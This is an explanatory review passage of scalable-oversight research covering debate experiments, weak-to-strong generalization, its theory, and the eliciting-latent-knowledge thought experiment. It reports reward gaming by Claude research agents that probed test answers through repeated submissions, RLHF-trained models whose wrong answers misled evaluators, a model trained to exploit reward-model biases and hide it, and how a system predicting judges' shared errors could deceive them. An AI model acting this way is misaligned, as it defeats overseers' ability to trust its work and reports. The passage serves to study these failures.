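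If a debate went on long enough, the debaters could reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. The researchers therefore scored judges by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 80% to 90% is worth 0.17 points, which justifies three more rounds but not four.

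Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. If anything, judges who had gained practice by then should have done better at consultancy.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow with the speakers' skill, since honest debaters would miss less and dishonest consultants would obscure more evidence. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, there was no difference between debate and consultancy, which could mean that the model was not yet skilled enough for having an opponent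 to matter.

With a stronger model, debate did produce better results than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to select the most persuasive. People answering questions about a story they could not see got 60% right without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. People who read the stories score at least 89% on questions of this kind, so debate brought the judges close to expert level. The researchers kept 21 of their original 30 judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They did not use the answer key to choose judges; doing so would have let expert knowledge into the experiment.

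AI judges scored 48% without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Some of the gap between consultancy and debate comes from the AI judge's gullibility. Julian Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which would keep any judge's score near 50%.

The certified quotations make judging easier in these experiments than in many real cases. Even if a debater is dishonest, the judge knows that the quoted words appear in the story, and a few sentences are often enough to settle the question. Someone judging a dispute between two surgeons or two research programmes may have no such text.

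### Debates on questions about the real world

People often already have opinions on real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate and consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computing and lab-grown embryo models. Their five experiments had 507 human participants in total, including 92 in the basic debate and 80 in consultancy.

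Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The first was that the government banned such flights, and the second was that it paid for research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. For this pair, the false belief was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

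Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. In the debates, about 21% of judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, about as many judges switched to the wrong answer as to the right one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it did after debate.

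These results favour debate less than they seem to. The debate group started ten points lower, worse than guessing, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores are only nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. The rules also made lying harder. To stop the debaters drifting into agreement, the researchers required the dishonest side to defend the false general belief as well, which an opponent could answer by describing Concorde. Even so, judges who started with the false belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate.

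Putting judges of the same debate into groups of three and weighting their votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another experiment, groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, but members' accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose.

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but debate did not reliably help them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. The models had already learned many of the facts, so the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made no overall difference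 to Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell slightly when it had been given a false belief.

Using more AI judges did not make up for the lack of a good one, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a question until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven that used different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, perhaps because their members were less likely to make the same errors.

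Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. That would explain why the clearest gains come from experiments in which the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. It also fits the results of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where AI judges did little better with debate than by answering directly when no text was hidden from them.

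### Whether the help beats trusting the AI

The studies differed in why the overseers knew less than the AI, where the correct answers came from, and what the help was compared with.

| Study | Why the overseers knew less | Source of the correct answers | What the help was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | No specialist knowledge, or five minutes with a story | Existing answer keys | People alone and the model alone |
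| Recchia and colleagues | No specialist knowledge | Subject experts | The same task without the added arguments or guidance, and the model alone |
| Parrish and colleagues | Limited time with a story | Existing answer key | Answering without a debate |
| Michael and colleagues | The story was hidden | Existing answer key, from people who had read the story | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | The story was hidden | Existing answer key, from people who had read the story | Consultancy and no help |
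| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar topics | The researchers, using published sources | The judges' own earlier answers and consultancy |

Carro and colleagues had no outside expert check their statements, so some of the answers they counted as correct may be open to dispute.

The last column matters more. Assigned consultants are wrong half of the time, so a comparison with them measures how well people cope with an expert who may be lying. This is useful to know because future systems might lie. Debate did better than consultancy in most of these comparisons.

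The evidence is much weaker that people do better with this help than they would by asking the AI and believing its answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge that could read the stories scored 92.5%, while people judging debates scored 88%. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% right before reading any debate, while people got 58% right after reading one. Anyone sure that these models were honest would have done better to ask them directly. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The best evidence that people can improve on a model's answers is still the QuALITY half of the 2022 experiment, where people working with the model beat its best solo score by ten points.

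Non-experts can get closer to expert accuracy with an AI's help, most reliably when they can check its claims against a text. This supports Cotra's hope in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the overseers mostly lacked information and the correct answers were already known. It is weaker evidence about overseers who could not follow the reasoning even with all the information.

These experiments also mostly leave out the training that Cotra had in mind. Recchia and colleagues tried it on a small scale, training GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two most successful non-experts had researched questions. They had it write similar records for new questions, then answer the questions with those records in view. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

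## Experiments in which a weak model trains a strong one

Experiments with people can take weeks, and few get as far as training a model. Researchers reach that step much sooner by replacing the weak human with a small language model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They named it after the effect they hoped to find, in which a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

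These experiments need three rounds of training. Researchers first train the small model, called the weak supervisor or teacher, on questions with correct answers. It then labels a new set of questions, getting some wrong. In the second round, researchers train the large model, called the student, on those labels. In the third, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score serves as the ceiling. This copy corresponds to the one that experts train in Cotra's design, except that an answer key replaces the experts.

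Researchers can repeat such an experiment with any two models on any task that has an answer key. They can also vary the capability gap far more than they could with people. The largest model that Burns and colleagues used took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

The experiment measures how much a capable student can learn from labels that remain poor. The teacher gets no help and never sees the student's answers, whereas debate and critique try to improve the overseer's judgements.

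### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 60%. PGR is zero when the student only matches its teacher and 100% when it matches the ceiling model.

Students with the same PGR can fall short of the ceiling by very different amounts. In the example, the student ends 8 points below the ceiling. With a teacher at 40% and the same PGR, it would score 64%, which is 16 points below. A method can therefore keep the same PGR as the capability gap widens, even though its students fall further below the ceiling.

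PGR also counts abilities the student already had as gains from the teacher. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher that scored 43.1% on a set of general knowledge tests. Their student scored 65.1% before any further training, 69.3% after training on the teacher's labels and 73.8% after training on correct answers. The formula above gives a PGR of 85%, but it would have given 72% even if the student had learned nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore divide the student's gain from the teacher's labels by its gain from correct answers, which gives 48%.

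### OpenAI's results

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family that had only learned to predict text. The models had to answer 22 sets of two-choice language questions, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two answers a person had preferred in ChatGPT's training data.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student gets larger | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
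| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Preferred chat answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | Extra training on the chat texts, without the ratings |

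Other researchers had already seen students outperform their teachers, though seldom with students so much more capable than the teacher. Here it happened almost every time, even though the training rewarded students for agreeing with the teacher. But the three tasks show no common rate at which a method gets worse as the gap between teacher and student widens, so they can't be used to predict how a method would do on a much stronger system. The poorest results came from predicting people's preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They measured only the reward models' accuracy, and did not train another model to produce answers that the reward models would score highly.

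The method that rewards confidence adds a term to the training loss that favours the student's own firm predictions, even where they disagree with the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the teacher and student were closer in capability, it did slightly worse than plain training. Because the method lets the student's predictions override the teacher's labels, it helps only where those predictions are better than the labels.

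The chain of models directly tests the idea that people could repeat a short step many times. A small model trained a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one still, which trained the final student, without anyone supplying correct answers along the way. The chain improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the chat data.

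Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which lets expert knowledge influence the methods through what Bowman and colleagues called the outer loop. To limit this, Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### Small models and people make different overseers

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the real problem, and both could make their results too optimistic.

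A student trained on flawed labels can learn to predict what its teacher would say, mistakes included. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. But before the experiments, the students had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and not on the output of small models. A future model may therefore easily predict what a human judge would say, and give that answer in place of a better one. Human errors may also differ in kind from those of a small model, particularly where many people share them.

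The second is that the students had probably already read good answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the tests appear all over the internet with correct answers written by people. For the largest models, putting five solved examples in the prompt often worked about as well as further training, so the knowledge was not hard to bring out. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to reach. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to teach image models that had learned from pictures without labels, and the students still did much better than their teacher.

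The experiments also differ from human oversight in a way that a better choice of data would not fix. A person overseeing an AI wants something from it, and part of the task is to find out what. The small model has no intentions for the student to discover, and the answer key fixes the goal in advance. The experiments therefore test whether a student can recover correct answers from bad labels, but they provide little evidence about whether it would recover a person's intentions from bad instructions.

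Burns and colleagues suggested checking the comparison by having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest models. *Confirmation bias* and the other studies with people did not do this, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test with human labels. The task was to guess a blogger's gender from a post, which language models do far better than people. Prompting a model with weak human labels did not bring out its full ability.

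### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 30% of them wrong, at random. The student trained on these labels can already tell praise from criticism, because it learned to do so when it was trained to predict text. The rule "praise is positive" agrees with 70% of the labels, and no other simple rule agrees with more. If the student adopts this rule, it will classify nearly every review correctly, despite the errors in its training labels.

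The student does better than its teacher only to the extent that it doesn't learn the teacher's errors, and it can learn errors that follow a pattern it recognises. Suppose the teacher marks every sarcastic review as positive. The rule that best fits these labels is "praise or sarcasm is positive". A student that can recognise sarcasm can learn this rule, and if it does, it will repeat the teacher's mistake every time.

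With unlimited labels and enough training, the strong model would learn all of the weak model's errors. Burns and colleagues saw the beginning of this. When the strong model was much more capable than the weak one, it often improved at first and then got worse during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points over the end of training. But finding that point requires correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

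### The disagreement bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student gains in a simple setting. The models predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. Disagreement between student and teacher is the average squared distance between their predictions. Then

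student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

This holds under three assumptions. The student must choose, from all the functions it could learn, the one closest to the teacher's labels. These functions must form a convex set, meaning a weighted average of any two is also in the set. And the set must contain the true function.

In a simple example, two molecules both have a true solubility of 3. The student has learned that such molecules are always equally soluble, so it must give both the same number. The teacher has not learned this and labels them 2 and 8, so its mean squared error is (1² + 5²)/2 = 13. The student answers 5 for both, because that is the single number closest to the two labels by this measure. Its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. Its own error is 2² = 4, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement (13 − 9).

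The proof represents the functions the student can learn as a flat sheet and the teacher's labels as a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet nearest the teacher. The truth is also on the sheet, so the line from teacher to student meets the line from student to truth at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result. If the sheet has edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the student then improves on the teacher by more than their disagreement.

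Another teacher might label both molecules 6. Its error is 9, so it is more accurate than the teacher that said 2 and 8. But the student can match these labels perfectly, so it also answers 6 and has an error of 9 instead of 4. Li and Cai (2026) generalise this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out others. In one of their examples, weak supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on where their errors lie. This is a problem for human oversight if people tend to share errors that a capable model can easily represent. Recruiting more accurate judges might then help less than recruiting judges whose mistakes follow no pattern.

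The guarantee fails if the truth is not among the functions the student can learn. Suppose the labels 2 and 8 were right, and the student's belief that the molecules are equally soluble is false. The student still answers 5 and still disagrees with the teacher by 9, but now it has an error of 9 after training on perfect labels. Someone who saw only the labels and the student's answers could not tell this case from the first. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where a strong model taught a weak one, and the disagreement matched the accuracy lost.

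Li and Cai prove that, for a broad family of simple student models, no amount of unlabelled data is enough in general to tell whether training on the weak labels helped. Some correct answers are also needed, though sometimes only a few. So a system's disagreement with its overseer is not enough to show that the system is more accurate than the overseer.

In practice the assumptions hold only roughly. When the student can come close to the truth but not reach it, or sees a limited number of labels, the bound needs extra error terms. Charikar and colleagues trained eight students, each with a different teacher, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fats. For the best student, the teacher's error minus the disagreement between teacher and student was 0.90, while the student's actual error was 1.07. The first figure still identified the best of the eight students, but calculating it requires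 the teacher's error, and therefore correct answers.

The functions form a convex set if researchers train only the last layer of a network, as is common, but generally not if they train the whole network. The original theorem also leaves out classification, where the model chooses between categories. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to the penalties used in classification. They also relaxed the convexity assumption by studying mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

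### What the student must already know

The student in the molecule example gained because it already knew something useful. Work from 2026 examines how much depends on this. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that has to find one direction in a space with very many dimensions. If it starts from a random direction, it learns next to nothing, even from correct labels. If earlier training has brought it close enough to the right direction, weak labels pull it closer still, up to a limit. For its squared distance from the truth, the limit in their bound is

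noise from the training steps + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the largest bias that the teacher's errors can introduce into a training step, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the truth. Doubling φ quadruples the second term, which more training does not remove.

Yao and colleagues then tested students saved at 154 points during the training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 points during that of OLMo-7B. The teachers were models with about a billion parameters, and the task was to predict which answers people or an AI had judged more helpful or less harmful. Roughly the first 15 saved versions of Pythia failed to beat their teachers. Later versions did, and the results improved for a while before levelling off. The agreement between theory and experiment is encouraging but fairly loose, because the theory represents all of a language model's initial training as one simple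 statistical procedure and the experiments covered only preference tasks.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) reach a similar result for small neural networks. Their student starts with the relevant feature narrowed down to a region of the space, and training on weak labels identifies the feature's exact direction. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that region, not the size of the whole space. The teacher's errors again limit the student's guaranteed accuracy.

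Burns and colleagues had found signs of this in real models. A simple linear classifier that they trained on a model's internal activity, using correct answers, scored 72% on average. After they had trained the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier scored 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct answers. Training on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, including answers that the teacher would have got wrong.

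Labels matter less when the model already has the concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that uses no labels and a task designed to make it fail. The researchers defined a good poem as one that contained the word "sun". The model had no reason to connect that word with quality, and its judgements were no better than random guesses.

These results suggest that weak supervision could work on a superhuman system if the system had already learned the relevant concept for other tasks. It might well have learned what makes a proof correct, for example. We can be less sure that it would have learned a concept such as "what this person would want after thinking it over", which it may not need for other tasks.

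### When more labels make the student worse

Training on more weak labels can remove the student's advantage over its teacher, even though more data usually helps in machine learning. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows this with a teacher and a student that both fit the same kind of linear formula. If the formula has 1,000 adjustable numbers, 1,000 labels are enough for the student to reproduce the teacher exactly, including its errors.

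With fewer labels, the student can copy only part of the teacher. It tends to keep the patterns along which the data vary most and lose the others. If the teacher's knowledge lies mainly in the patterns the student keeps and its errors mainly in those the student loses, the student loses more error than knowledge and outperforms the teacher. With too few labels, it also loses too much knowledge. The range of label counts that lets the student outperform the teacher depends on how noisy the teacher is and how unevenly the data vary, and there is no such range if the data vary equally in every direction.

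In a second model, the student has more features than the teacher. Adding labels still hurts if labels are the scarcest resource, because the student learns more of the teacher's error with each one. More labels help if the student's features are scarcer than the labels, because the limited features then filter the teacher's error.

Simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) show the same pattern in a small neural network. A student trained on 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly and was about as accurate as its teacher. With 2,000 labels, it became more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. Zeinalpour and Najafi also point to a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which too many labels from a teacher eliminated the student's gain even when the capability gap was wide.

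Developers can end up with too many ratings, even though human ratings are expensive, because a reward model trained on human ratings can score as many answers as they like. The reward model also learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that throwing out wrong labels, the obvious remedy, also lowers the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then does badly on hard ones. A two-stage method that improved both the labels and the questions reached a PGR of up to 100% in mathematics on some models.

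Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. They then keep only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. The student that had reached 69.3% with unfiltered labels reached 73.7% with filtered ones, 0.1 points below the ceiling. Across eight pairs of teacher and student on general knowledge, the filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

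The small network has to learn from correct answers, though they can come from a different test of the same kind. It became less reliable when the researchers moved it between types of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also depends on access to the supervisor's internal workings, and nobody can read a person's neurons to find out which of their ratings to trust.

### Claude agents search for better methods

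Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, researchers can hand the search for better methods to AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes one such attempt, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers was better.

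Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. This is a very large improvement on the type of task where Burns and colleagues had done worst, although the agents worked many more hours than the researchers.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematical answers and 47% in checking computer code, which was still about twice the human result. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this second method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for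 code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training produced a gain of half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic described the method used there as the agents' most effective in its announcement, but according to the technical report, that method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. The method with the 97% result has therefore not been tested at that scale.

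The method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher chooses answer A, is right 70% of the time on such questions, and the student gives A only a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

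so the corrected label favours B. If the student gives A a 50% chance, the result is 70% and the teacher's label stands. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the answers in the production data, so there was little to correct the labels with. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B and did not let it reason first. That is plausible, but untested. They also observe that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with.

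The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which AI had written them and found which groups were more often correct.
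- Some trained the same model with many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next.
- Some changed a single answer, submitted the results again and watched whether PGR went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The agents could submit results as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues report that only a very strict limit, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours, stopped the cheating. So many attempts also inflate the scores of honest work, because the agents could keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. The results in mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence than the 97%, though they are less impressive, at least for code.

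In a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, similar agents worked on ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects could eventually train agents to judge fuzzy research tasks, which have no such test. Until then, the agents need a score to work towards, and people have to make sure it can be trusted.

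## Whether the system can predict what will fool its judges

Burns and colleagues warned that a future model could easily predict what a human judge would say, and give that answer instead of a better one. Yudkowsky's first condition, that the system cannot model human psychology in detail, would then no longer hold.

### How an answer comes to mislead a judge

People can accept a wrong answer from an AI even when the AI hasn't predicted what will fool them. Sometimes the answer just happens to be wrong in a way the judge misses. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

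Training can also reward misleading answers. If judges keep approving a certain kind of wrong answer, the system will give more of them, and it need not represent why they fool the judges. Similarly, a moth's camouflage fools birds even though the moth knows nothing about birds.

Yudkowsky's condition concerns a system that uses a model of its judge to choose what to say. This matters most when the judge changes, because habits learned from one group of raters may not work on another, while a system that predicts people could adjust to a new judge, even an expert checker, within one conversation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that they deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models and conceal that it does so. They made it for people who audit AI systems to practise on, so it does not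 show that ordinary training produces such systems.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more misleading when nobody intends it to. They trained two small models, one on questions about the QuALITY stories and one on programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, though the share of correct answers hardly changed. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

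| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted approval by people who had judged similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preference of ordinary chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used their full three minutes on the stories, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting model's mistakes misled people far less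 often.

The experiment is an example of training that rewards misleading answers. It doesn't show that the models could predict an individual judge, because they never dealt with the evaluators during training. The experiment also tested a deception detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

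Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so training could only teach it to sound right. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

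They then gave a newer model and its reward model the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or one of their smaller changes also made a difference. They tested only one of the three settings in the table and did not repeat the study with people.

The original researchers defended both choices in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They wrote that shortened texts are common outside the largest companies, and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

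The critique greatly weakens the story results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally let the model read the document it has to answer questions about. Although a reward model that cannot check the source resembles an overseer judging work beyond their ability, the model being trained mostly had no way to know the right answer either. The worry about advanced systems is that they will know the right answer and say something else. The programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

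### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about a system that has the right answer. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, predicts the effects of a sequence of actions and what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow, such as when a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera.

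If people are right about every training case, two very different reporters would give the same answers and have the same training loss. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer. When the thief fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

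Human mistakes make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, a perfect translator disagrees with 20 of the labels, while a perfect simulator disagrees with none. Collecting more labels from the same people would strengthen this effect.

A more capable system may also be more likely to become a simulator. One reason is simply that a weak system cannot predict people well. Christiano and colleagues give another, which concerns how complicated each reporter has to be. A simulator needs a description of how people reason, and the length of that description, H, does not depend on the AI. A translator needs a rule that connects each human concept to whatever the predictor keeps track of. If the predictor tracks ordinary objects, the rule for "the diamond is in the room" is short. If it tracks atoms, or something stranger, the rule may be very long. Let T(n) be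 its length for a predictor of size n. Training that prefers simple solutions then favours the translator only while

T(n) < H

and T(n) may grow with the predictor while H stays the same.

The argument concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues call it "not obvious" which reporter training would find, but they wanted a method that works even if training tends to find the simulator. They saw more hope in penalising computing time. This would favour the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, over the simulator, which has to reason through the human point of view separately. The penalty helps only if the training cases are hard enough for the difference in computing time to matter. Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes is mildly encouraging, but the teachers were smaller models rather than people.

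Sandwiching can expose some human simulators. If a model has learned to say what unaided novices would say, the expert checkers will mark it down. But if the novices, with their tools, judge every test question correctly, a model that predicts their verdicts gets the same grade as one that reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty when they imagined better-informed people supplying the labels, because a reporter can simulate a better-informed person too. The model that predicts verdicts and the model that reports the truth differ only on questions that the assisted judges get wrong, and once the system surpasses the experts, there may be nobody who can mark those answers.

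### When judges share a mistake

As with the film reviews, a model can ignore random errors in its labels more easily than errors that follow a pattern. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. Yudkowsky has argued that human raters' errors are regular and predictable.

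Voting shows the difference clearly. Suppose eleven judges decide independently between two answers, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Now suppose that on some question a shared bias, such as trust in a confident tone, lowers each judge's chance to 40%. The majority is then right only about 25% of the time. More judges make this worse, and with 101 of them the figure is about 2%.

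The panel's average score can hide the problem. If the bias affects one question in ten, eleven judges are right about 85% of the time overall and 101 judges about 90%. The larger panel has the higher average, but it is almost always wrong on the affected questions. A system that can identify those questions can reliably deceive it.

A more diverse jury helps if the bias is common in one group and rare in another. If only five of the eleven judges have the bias, the majority verdict is correct about 68% of the time. Diversity doesn't help with biases that nearly everyone has, and finding judges with different weaknesses requires knowing those weaknesses.

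Weighting votes by confidence could also help. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This is about 0.85 at 70% and −0.41 at 40%, where the negative weight means that the vote counts against the answer the judge chose. Researchers seldom know p for a given question, so they have to use the judge's stated confidence instead. That worked in Carro and colleagues' groups of three, but confidence stops being useful if training raises it for wrong answers as well as right ones. In Wen and colleagues' study of story questions, once the model had been trained with RLHF, evaluators were completely confident about more of the wrong answers they accepted.

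*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as open questions how to pool raters and weight them by confidence, and whether discussion or more time to reflect would improve the training signal. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue for studying it with the tools of cognitive and social science.

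UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a form of debate that would tolerate some systematic errors. Alice argues for a claim, Bob tries to refute it, and human judges answer the small questions the argument rests on. The judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones, so Bob may overrule them on any questions he chooses, up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold despite any errors within that limit.

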